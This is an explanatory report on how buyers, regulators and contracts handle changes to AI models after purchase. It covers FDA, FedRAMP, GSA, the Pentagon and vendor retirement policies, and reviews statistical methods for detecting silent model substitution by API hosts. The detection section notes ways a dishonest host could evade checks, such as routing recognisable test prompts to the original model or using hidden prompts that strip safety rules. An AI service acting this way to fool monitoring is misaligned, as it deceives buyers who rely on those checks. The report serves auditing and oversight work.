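The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If FDA authorizes both, the company can make the planned changes later without seeking authorization again.

The plan has three parts, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The first describes the changes, which should be few and specific, the second sets out how the company will develop and test them, with pass marks fixed in advance, and the third assesses their benefits and risks. If a change is not in the plan, the ordinary rules determine whether it needs a new submission. A change in the plan will probably need one if the company departs from the agreed method or the new version misses its pass mark. Selling a device that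 departs from its plan is generally illegal. FDA (2025) lists the August 2025 version of the guidance as final.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's statistical targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it clears). The developers used each patient's data in only one stage of training or testing. They also had to confirm that the new version did no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients.

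Of the three approaches, FDA's deals most directly with behaviour, because a new version has to pass a test before anyone uses it. A private buyer such as the insurer could do the same without a regulator. Its approval could list the changes the vendor may make, the tests each new version must pass and what happens if a version fails. But an agent has no single measure of success like sensitivity, so the insurer would have to decide, for example, how many attempts to trick it the agent should resist.

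The plans also assume that the company can predict its changes. This is reasonable for a company that retrains its own model, but not for one that rents a model and may learn of a replacement only weeks ahead. In an August 2026 discussion paper, FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The options FDA is considering range from keeping internal records of a change to obtaining FDA's authorization before making it. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by the consultancy Innolitics, adds that FDA might have manufacturers retest a modified device on the capabilities it showed before it went on sale. Comments closed on October 19, 2026, and these are still only options.

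Few manufacturers have used change control plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among the 168 devices that FDA authorized in 2024, or 16.7%. FDA authorized most of those devices before it issued its final guidance that December, and some manufacturers may have had no changes to plan. Still, RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that a research letter in JAMA Health Forum covering 2023 to 2025 also found that most manufacturers did not use the plans.

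The European Commission has proposed similar plans for medical devices. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, welcome the idea but object that the plans would cover only changes a manufacturer can anticipate when it applies, and that anticipating changes is often impossible for innovative AI. They add that in the US, how much flexibility a plan provides has depended on what the regulator would accept.

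### Notice or permission

In its April 2025 draft, *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard*, FedRAMP argued for requiring notice rather than permission and called the old process a "devastating bottleneck". It argued that waiting for permission kept new features from agencies, raised costs and led vendors to run separate versions of their services for the government. It also thought the delays made services less secure by holding up improvements. Because many agencies share each service, one slow official could delay a change for all of them, and FedRAMP concluded that no single agency should be able to block an improvement.

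This argument is strongest for security fixes, since customers remain exposed while an official considers the fix. It is weaker for a new model, which may resist some attacks better and others worse. But if an AI model's developer is about to retire the old version, an official who refuses permission for the new one may have to go without the service, a problem FedRAMP doesn't mention.

The main objection to relying on vendor notice is that the vendor classifies its own changes. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0009 Significant Change Notification Technical Assistance* makes the vendor "solely responsible" for choosing the category, and the final rules also leave the choice to the vendor. A vendor must wait six weeks before starting a change it calls transformative, but it can start one it calls adaptive at once and need not tell anybody about one it calls routine. The vendor must keep records of how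 it decided, but it has to make them available only to FedRAMP, whereas the draft would also have let agencies and assessors see them.

FedRAMP dropped or relaxed other safeguards between the draft and the final rules. The draft barred vendors from making a transformative change unless an independent assessor agreed. It also required a plan for reversing the change, and recommended that vendors leave agencies out of the change by default where possible. In the final rules, FedRAMP only recommends an assessor's review, and only where the decision needs human judgement. It removed the requirement for a reversal plan and the recommendation to leave agencies out by default.

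Another objection is that notice of a new model may come too late to be useful. Google released Gemini 4 Neon eight days after Gemini 4 Carbon. If a certified service had added each on its release day as an adaptive change, agencies could have received the notice about Carbon after their staff had started using Neon. Vendors also send agencies a quarterly report, but Davis Wright Tremaine lists only transformative changes among the report's required contents, so the report might not mention a new model.

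An agency that dislikes a change can complain to the vendor or stop using the service, though it can't easily leave if its work depends on the service. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the 2026 rules, requires an agency to tell FedRAMP if a vendor's reports raise concerns serious enough that it might stop using the service. FedRAMP can use these notices to spot problems across agencies.

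Monitoring the vendor's change process, as OMB prefers, has the same weakness as relying on a SOC 2 report. The process can be sound without testing whether a new model is easier to trick.

Notice is probably still better than advance permission for most changes, because permission can take months and a model may be in service for only weeks. But agencies should get notice before a vendor switches the model inside an agent that can send email or alter records, and FedRAMP's adaptive category doesn't guarantee that. FedRAMP can require a vendor to seek advance approval under a corrective action plan or another formal agreement. An agency that wants earlier notice from a vendor in good standing has to negotiate it in the contract, and GSA has drafted a clause for AI purchases that addresses new versions.

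## What purchase contracts say about new versions

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts through which other federal agencies buy goods and services. In March 2026, it published a draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which sets conditions for companies that supply AI under those contracts. Most of the clause covers topics such as data ownership, foreign components and political neutrality, but one paragraph covers what happens when a model changes after purchase. GSA revised the draft in June and put a final version into effect on October 19.

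The duties fall on the contractor, the company that signs with GSA. Many contractors build their software around a model they rent from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, as the maker of the insurer's agent may do.

### The March 2026 draft

Four terms in the March draft affect new versions:

- **Parallel access.** Before it withdraws or replaces a model, the contractor must make a "reasonable effort" to let the government use the successor alongside it. The overlap must last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one.
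- **Notice of weakening.** The contractor has seven days to report a change after identifying that it materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the output worse or less truthful.
- **Notice of new suppliers.** The contractor must give 30 days' notice before it adds or materially changes a service provider, which is any outside company that supplies, runs or licenses the AI.
- **Government testing.** The government may test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, in the configuration its staff use. The contractor must provide tools for running those tests automatically on the live system.

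The term on new suppliers in GSA's draft covers a switch to another developer's model on the same cloud host, which FedRAMP's rules can miss. The new developer would count as a new service provider because it licenses the model, so the agency would get 30 days' notice of the switch.

A contractor could arguably meet the draft's reasonable-effort standard for parallel access just by asking the developer to keep the old model running, even if the developer refuses. The draft also doesn't define major and minor versions, though their testing periods differ by 15 days. Vendors' model names don't settle which versions are major. For example, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon share a number but differ in how long they can reason.

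A contractor must report a weakening within seven days of identifying it, which may be long after it began. OpenAI explained its accidental cut to GPT-5.2's reasoning time only on the day it fixed the problem, 25 days after the cut. A contractor that first learned of a similar change from such an explanation could report it seven days later, 32 days after the change, and still be on time.

Stricter safety filters would not trigger this notice unless they made the output worse. But another part of the March draft required the system to show its "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale". A buyer of Claude Fable 5 could have seen from that record when Claude Opus 4.8 had answered instead.

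An agency and a contractor could also agree to change the terms on parallel access and notice for a particular order. The draft didn't list the government's testing right among the terms they could change.

### What the June draft changed

GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) opened the revised clause to public comment from June 17 to August 3. The new draft covered only large language models, and only where they processed government data.

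Its terms on change were stricter. According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the two drafts, contractors would have to give 30 days' written notice of any planned material change. Material changes would include adding or replacing a model, reducing the protection of government data, and changing the model to comply with foreign law. In an emergency, the contractor could make the change first, but would have to notify the government immediately and describe how it could repair or reverse the change. Every notice would have to describe the change, its drawbacks and how the contractor had evaluated it.

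These terms would have given agencies notice of a new model before the switch, which FedRAMP's rules don't guarantee.

The revised text kept the March version's overlap periods of 30 and 15 days and virtually the same "reasonable efforts" standard, although the law firm PilieroMazza described these terms as "far less burdensome" than the earlier ones. The government also kept its right to run tests without disclosing them, but it would now have to explain its findings to a contractor before making the contractor pay for a failure.

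The June draft exempted models embedded in a "common commercial product", such as a word processor, and models incidental to the main purpose of the purchase. These exemptions might have kept many of the AI features that vendors add to approved software outside the contract's change terms. The draft was also unclear about what would happen if a vendor added a model to its product after signing and the model later became central to the product, a question raised by the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies.

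### The contractor's lack of control

Industry's main objection was that most contractors can't make a model's developer tell them about changes. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell to the government, argued that a contractor often won't know about a change unless the developer publishes release notes. Under the June draft, contractors would have to pass the clause's duties on to their suppliers or obtain signed statements of compliance. According to the Coalition, the big model developers use standard terms that they won't negotiate, and don't issue such statements for individual contracts.

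The Business Software Alliance (2026) called this a demand to "flow up" duties to companies that are often not parties to the contract. Its members include OpenAI and Microsoft as well as companies that build on other firms' models, so it speaks partly for the developers who would receive these demands. PSC (2026), another contractors' group, raised the same problem for developers of open-weight models, who may have no dealings with the contractor because anyone can download their models.

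The Coalition asked GSA to require notice only of changes that a contractor knows about or could reasonably discover from what the developer discloses. This would be fairer to the contractor but would give the agency little if the contractor only has to pass on release notes, which the agency could read itself. The Coalition's argument is also weaker for a contractor that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, because that contractor decides when to replace the weights and can easily give 30 days' notice.

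The Coalition's alternative is more promising. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model developers and publish a list of those it accepts for contractors to choose from. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small reseller, and the company that makes the change would have to give notice.

### Breadth of the notice and secrecy of the tests

Industry groups also thought the June draft would produce too many notices. The draft defined a material change as one that "could affect" trustworthiness, security or operational integrity. FedRAMP's definition of a significant change is narrower because it requires a likely and substantive effect. The Association for Competitive Technology argued that almost any software change could meet GSA's test, and that contractors might have to report hundreds of changes a day to an official who doesn't know how the system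 works. The association suggested limiting the definition to changes likely to have an effect, taking into account the importance of the part that changed.

That seems a sensible correction for ordinary software updates, but with model weights the contractor would still have to judge how likely a change in behaviour was before it had much evidence.

The Business Software Alliance objected that 30 days' notice doesn't suit services that developers update continuously, and that vendors might have to run a separate version for the government. It also warned that waiting 30 days to install a security patch would leave agencies exposed. The June draft's emergency exception largely resolves the problem with urgent patches, but the concern about separate versions is harder to dismiss because a developer that replaces a model for all its customers at once can't easily keep the old one for a single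 agency.

Contractors disliked the government's testing right because they wouldn't know what the tests measured. The Business Software Alliance wanted agencies to use public benchmarks, announce tests in advance and limit their frequency. It added that many contractors lack the tools for automated testing. The Association for Competitive Technology asked for at least a general description of the tests when the contract is signed, though it accepted the main argument for secrecy, that a company could otherwise build its model to pass a specific test.

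For security, there is a good case for telling contractors what the tests cover but keeping the individual tests secret. A contractor can prepare a model to resist instructions hidden in emails without seeing the emails the agency will test it with.

### The clause in force

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can make before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contracting officers could use the clause before its October 19 effective date and may add it to existing contracts. The clause remains GSA's policy until the agency withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. GSA will later hold a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, but it has not set a date.

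According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, the clause covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. This closes much of the gap left by the June exemptions. GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the contract programme through which many companies sell commercial products to agencies.

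Will reports that the final clause keeps the seven-day notice for changes that materially weaken guardrails or make output worse. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the clause also combines notice of model changes with access to the successor model and tests run by the buyer. The government can now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem.

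GSA made one duty stricter and eased others. Contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, where the June draft required only "due diligence". They now need to report only material violations of the clause within 72 hours, where the June draft required them to report any known violation. They also need to pass the clause's duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, a change Nvidia had requested, arguing that obligations should "follow the data".

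This limit suits privacy rules better than it suits rules on notice of new versions. Suppose an agency's agent runs on a cloud host that offers models from several developers. The host handles the agency's emails, but the model's developer may never see them. The developer would then seem to fall outside the duties that contractors must pass on, even though it decides what changes in the next version. The contractor would depend on whatever notice the developer gives its ordinary customers.

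GSA accepted some of industry's requests (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Much of the earlier criticism had concerned other parts of the clause. Objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia covered, among other things, the treatment of open-source AI and the rules on political bias (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

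### Military buyers

The Pentagon has put more weight on getting new models quickly. In January 2026, it adopted a purchasing criterion that the latest models be deployable within 30 days of public release. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued that June, also concerns national security agencies. Neither policy replaces GSA's clause for civilian agencies, because that clause binds companies that sell through GSA's contracts.

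GSA's 30-day period keeps the old model available while an agency tests the new one, and the Pentagon's limits how long its staff wait for the new one. A vendor could satisfy both by offering a new model on release day and leaving the old one running for a month, but the buyer's reviewers would be pressed for time. If they have to test a model before approving it, the Pentagon's criterion gives them less than a month, while the insurer in the earlier examples might take four months.

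The two sets of buyers also overlap. The Business Software Alliance points out that military and intelligence units place a substantial share of the orders under GSA's contracts. It expects GSA's terms to conflict with a law passed for the 2026 fiscal year, which restricts the clauses the Pentagon can impose on subcontractors that supply commercial products. Once the Pentagon publishes its list of permitted clauses, its buyers could require contractors to pass GSA's terms on to a model's developer only if those terms were on the list. Two agencies using the same GSA contract might then have different rights to learn about a new version.

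### The dispute over Anthropic

A court case between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about what a vendor could do to a model after selling access to it. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). A buyer that depends on a model for military work has reason to care whether a vendor that objects to the work can change how the model behaves.

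In August, a federal court in California had reached a different result in a case about a parallel designation under another law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic by designating it because of its public position. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic, like any company that serves a model from its own computers, can change the model's weights, filters or system prompt. OpenAI and Google have done so many times without any dispute with their customers. Excluding one vendor leaves a buyer exposed to the same risk from the next, so a buyer that finds the risk unacceptable has to run the model itself or control when updates reach it.

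GSA's drafts tried to limit the vendor's power to add restrictions by barring a system from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The March text added that this did not require retraining the model. Under a term like this, the vendor can still add a new restriction, but the buyer then has a legal claim.

The case has also made some vendors worry about the government's power as a buyer. The Association for Competitive Technology, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic, cites the dispute in its objections to GSA's undisclosed tests. It fears that officials could change the tests after signing a contract because they dislike how a company negotiated.

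### What AI vendors promise other customers

Buyers without GSA's bargaining power mostly get the developers' standard terms. The developers' main published commitment on new versions is the notice they give before retiring an old one, which is usually longest at OpenAI and least predictable at Google. A buyer who wants to rely on such a policy should have the contract refer to it, because a vendor can change a web page more easily than a signed agreement.

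The table compares the overlap in four recent model retirements with the 30 days of parallel access in GSA's drafts. The overlap runs from the release of a newer model to the day the vendor shuts down the old one or redirects its requests.

| Model leaving service | Newer model used for comparison | Notice | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, dated versions | GPT-6 Sol | 92 days | 114 days |
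| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 days | 122 days |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | 14 days | 35 days |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | None | 36 days |

All four overlaps exceed 30 days, so in these cases GSA's drafts required nothing ordinary customers didn't already have. Notice was much less reliable. Gemini 3.7 Flash is the clearest example, because customers had five weeks to test its replacement, but Google had not told them they needed to.

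The overlap also exists only when the vendor gives the new model its own name. When OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias to another model, or changed GPT-5.2's reasoning time in ChatGPT, customers could not keep the old behaviour under the old name. Retirement policies don't cover changes like these. The Business Software Alliance considers release notes and trust centres the normal commercial way to announce them, and wanted GSA to accept those channels instead of individual letters.

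### What each right gives the buyer

Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause at their next renewal, but acknowledges that they lack GSA's bargaining power. The insurer probably could not persuade OpenAI or Anthropic to change their standard terms. It has a better chance with the smaller company that sells it the agent.

Notice gives the insurer time to decide whether to test, restrict or stop using the agent. To avoid the problem that contractors raised with GSA, the contract should cover things the agent's maker controls or knows. The maker can promise 30 days' notice before it changes the system prompt, the tools or its choice of model. It can also promise to forward any notice from the model's developer within, say, two working days. If the developer gives 60 days' notice, the insurer gets nearly all of that time. The promise to forward notices doesn't cover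 changes that the developer never announces.

Parallel access lets the insurer give the old and new versions the same emails and compare the results before its customers depend on the new one. It also lets the insurer return to the old version if the new one fails, which notice alone would not allow. The maker has to keep its own software compatible with both models for this to work. The contract should also say who decides when to switch, because access to a new version is of limited use if the maker can move live traffic to it on the first day.

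Exit rights are most useful when the insurer can't accept the new version and the old one is about to be withdrawn. GSA's March draft required contractors to let agencies export their data, conversation histories and custom knowledge bases in standard formats, with enough information to rebuild them elsewhere. The Business Software Alliance cautioned that a customer may still be unable to move a whole service and use it without adapting it. A replacement would also need security approval, so the insurer might have its data back months before it could use another agent.

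A buyer with an exit right may still have to pay the cost of leaving. GSA's drafts made contractors pay for decommissioning if the government terminated the contract because they had broken its rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. Neither draft made them pay if the government left because the system had become less resistant to attack. The final clause caps decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause. A private buyer more worried about leaks than about political bias should negotiate the right to leave without a penalty, and to get back fees paid in advance, if the system fails a security test.

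Audit rights traditionally let a customer inspect a vendor's records, which can show whether the vendor followed its own procedures. GSA's clause gives the buyer a right to test the system, which is more useful for new versions because the buyer can look for changes the vendor missed or failed to report. The insurer would need permission to send test emails to the live agent whenever it chose, in the configuration its staff use. It would also need someone to write the tests and read the results. A good result would apply only to the version tested, so the insurer would have to repeat the tests to learn whether the result still held.

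## Checking which model is being served

The insurer can send test emails to its agent, but it also needs to tell from the replies whether the model is still the one it approved. Asking the agent which model it runs on doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models could usually name their family and developer but gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt was generally enough to make models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba claim to be Meta's Llama.

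Comparing individual replies doesn't work either, because a model normally chooses its words partly at random. Cai and colleagues turned this randomness off, sent 100 requests for two open-weight models to several hosts, and ran the same requests on their own copies. The replies still never matched exactly, probably because of small variations in how graphics processors calculate and differences in the hosts' software.

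A buyer therefore has to collect two sets of replies and test whether they come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible reply has the same probability in both.

### Same model, changed model or worse model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether two sets of model outputs come from the same distribution. The test assumes that they do, and rejects that assumption if the sets differ by more than chance would explain. A good test has a low false-alarm rate and high power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

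The source of the reference replies determines what a difference means. To check whether a service runs the named model, the buyer compares its replies with those of a trusted copy, such as published weights run on the buyer's own computers or the developer's own API. To check whether the model has changed since approval, the buyer compares the service's replies with its earlier ones, so the insurer should save a set on the day it approves the agent. If the host substituted a cheaper model before that day and kept it, the service's replies would match the saved set but not the trusted copy's replies.

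A new model can answer differently from the old one and just as well, so detecting a change doesn't show that the model has become worse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between hosts' replies explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores differed on a set of programming problems. A change of model can also leave scores almost the same. On a broad knowledge test, Cai and colleagues measured 78.2% for Llama 3 70B at its original precision and 77.8% with its weights rounded to eight bits. A buyer who tracked only that score would probably not notice the rounding, though the rounding might not matter for claims emails.

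To measure the distance between two sets of replies, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word). They add the average count for pairs within the reference set to the average for pairs within the host's set, then subtract twice the average for pairs with one reply from each. If the average is 12 within each set and 9 between them, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Two sets from the same model give a distance near zero. With about ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77% against changes such as rounded weights.

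In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a particular model) where nine companies offered Llama models. Eleven endpoints served something different from the weights Meta had published, and some differed from those weights as much as another model would. Each test cost less than $1.

Resellers may be even less reliable. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 46% of 24 endpoints at companies reselling leading models failed an identity check. In one case, customers who paid for GPT-5 got GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

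### Log probability tracking

Before a model outputs a token, it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some hosts return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the reply. A log probability of 0 means a probability of 100%, and −0.50 means about 61%. These numbers carry more information than the text, but they vary slightly between identical requests because the host processes each request alongside others and may send it to different hardware.

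Chauvin and colleagues developed a method, log probability tracking, that allows for this variation:

1. Send the letter "x" several times, ask for a single token in reply, and save the log probabilities. Repeat this on a later date.
2. If a token is missing from one of the responses, fill the gap with the lowest log probability in that response.
3. Average each token's log probability on each date.
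4. Find the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. The result is the test statistic, S.
5. Shuffle the responses between the dates many times, recalculate S each time, and count how often it is at least as large as the original.

In symbols, S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n, where n is the number of tokens and aᵢ and bᵢ are token i's averages on the two dates.

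Suppose the maker of the insurer's agent sends four requests on approval day and four today, and the host returns log probabilities for three tokens.

| Token | Average on approval day | Average today | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| "I" | −1.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| "What" | −2.50 | −2.20 | 0.30 |

The statistic is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.23. The shuffling in step 5, called a permutation test, checks whether chance could easily produce a value that large. If nothing has changed, it shouldn't matter which date each response came from. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. If the responses within each date differ by only a few hundredths, just two of these divisions give a value as high as 0.23: the real one and the same one with the dates swapped. The p-value is then 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below the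 usual threshold of 0.05, so the maker would conclude that something has changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. They made these versions by training the models further, deleting weights or adding random noise. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that it scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

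| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Correct answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Replies of up to 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The evidence that log probability tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions is weak, because their margins of error overlap. But tracking costs far less and detected smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the algebra questions required one in 16 to be deleted and model equality testing required half.

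### How often endpoints change

An hourly test with a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. For live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the example above would not have counted.

They checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The table shows the six providers with more than ten endpoints. "Years observed" is the total observation time across all of a provider's endpoints.

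| Provider | Endpoints | Years observed | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.9 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |

Chauvin and colleagues describe the changes as undocumented, and no provider confirmed any of them. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about the earlier changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

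Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. These can change in service even though their published weights stay the same, because each host decides how to run them. There were no changes at OpenAI in 6.9 years of observation, which is some evidence that its dated versions stay fixed, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 changes a year.

The overall rate could be too low, because the strict rule misses small changes, or too high, because some of the 37 may have been harmless. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

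Most endpoints don't return the log probabilities that this kind of monitoring needs. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests through OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, and got log probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%). In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI returned them but Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock did not. A provider can also make the checks more expensive, as OpenAI did on September 24, 2025, when it started requiring replies of at least 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. A dishonest host could recognise any fixed test prompt, such as the letter "x", and send it to the original model.

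### Detecting changes from text alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that detects model changes without log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. With randomness set to its minimum, a model gives the same first token every time for most prompts, but for these it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie.

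The researchers find such prompts by sending many short random ones three times each and keeping those that don't always get the same reply. They then record 50 replies to each of five prompts as a reference. Each later check takes only three replies per prompt. On altered open-weight models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. The researchers found at least one usable prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

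They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days around January 2026, and eight showed a lasting change. That is at least 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. But eight changes is a small number, and the researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the two rates don't show that hosts now change models more often.

One of the eight matched a public notice. On January 29, the host Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to one with 14 billion. The old name kept working, as it did when Google rerouted requests for retired Gemini models, but checks costing a few cents a month would have warned of the change.

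The insurer can't run either method itself, because its emails reach the model only through the agent. The agent's maker can run them, and the contract could require it to do so and to report any alarms to the insurer.

### Comparing a host with a trusted copy

A buyer who suspects that a host has substituted another model can compare the host's replies with those of the real one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test in which the buyer sends 100 ordinary prompts to the host, once each, and runs each prompt 100 times on a trusted copy of the model. The buyer then ranks each token in a reply by how likely the trusted model was to produce it at that point, with the most likely token ranked first, and scores the reply by the average logarithm of these ranks.

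If the host's reply to a prompt scores higher than 93 of the 100 trusted replies, its rank is 0.93. A host that runs the same model should produce ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many fall near one end, the buyer concludes that the models differ. The prompts look like normal traffic and the buyer never repeats one, so a dishonest host would struggle to pick them out.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that sent anywhere from none to all of their requests to an altered model. Averaged over that range, the test flagged the host 39% to 64% of the time when the altered model's weights were rounded to four bits, and 86% to 90% of the time when the model had a hidden system prompt designed to remove its safety rules. When the weights were rounded to eight bits, the test flagged the host only 5% to 13% of the time, hardly better than its 5% false-alarm rate.

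Honest hosts can also fail a check. Each chooses its own randomness setting, penalty for repeated words and default system prompt, usually without documenting them, and these choices change the text without changing the model. In the same study, a test based on matching characters flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial because the host left out the space at the start of each reply. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

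In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) deal with this by looking for individual replies that don't fit. They reason that an honest host's settings shift all its replies together, while a host that sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model produces a few odd replies among many normal ones.

The buyer first scores each reply by how surprising it would be if the named model had written it, measured in standard deviations from that model's typical output. The buyer then adjusts the assumed level of randomness until the scores centre on zero, which removes most of the shift common to all the scores, and counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the real model with 16 to 19 combinations of settings an honest provider might use and took the highest count that any combination was likely to produce. In one set of tests, the alarm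 went off if more than seven of 200 replies scored above 3.

API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest. When a host substituted 10% of its replies, API-TAIL detected it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The requests cost less than $0.16, and the test also needed a few minutes on a graphics processor. Under the same conditions, the rank-based test and model equality testing had no power in the settings where Mei and colleagues could compare them.

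In all three weak results, the substitute was the previous release of the named model, at the same size. In one setting, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies coming from the older release. This is a serious gap for security approvals, since a host mixing up two releases is a more ordinary risk than a host swapping in another company's model.

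The results also depend heavily on which settings the test counts as honest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. They flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of tests on short replies and 99% of tests on longer ones.

Both methods require the model's weights, so a buyer can't use them on Claude, GPT or Gemini models. A buyer who gets such a model from a reseller can use the developer's own API as the trusted copy. A buyer who gets it directly from the developer has no outside reference and can test only whether the model has changed since the first set of replies.

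### Testing which tools a model chooses

Tests on text work poorly for some agents because the service may return only the tool call. Wang and colleagues therefore compare which tools a model picks, since models have stable preferences between equivalent tools, apparently because of their training. In AgentProv, each of 20 scenarios gives the model a neutral request and several tools that would do the job equally well. One scenario, for example, asks it to schedule a meeting and offers three ways to create a calendar entry. The tester runs each scenario 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools, and records how often the model chooses each one.

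For each scenario, the test squares the difference between the two models' shares for each choice and adds the squares. If one model picks the first of two tools 80% of the time and the other picks it 60% of the time, the sum for that scenario is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The test statistic is the average of these sums over all scenarios, and a permutation test sets the threshold. The full test takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1.

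Wang and colleagues distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when they compared a model with itself. They did the same for nine closed OpenAI models, and found that a reseller's versions of all nine matched OpenAI's own.

They then added harmless system prompts to five models without changing the weights. AgentProv wrongly reported a different model in one of 15 tests (7%), compared with 67% for model equality testing and 53% for the rank-based test. This matters because 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints they examined did not follow the model's official prompt format, in some cases because they added a hidden system prompt.

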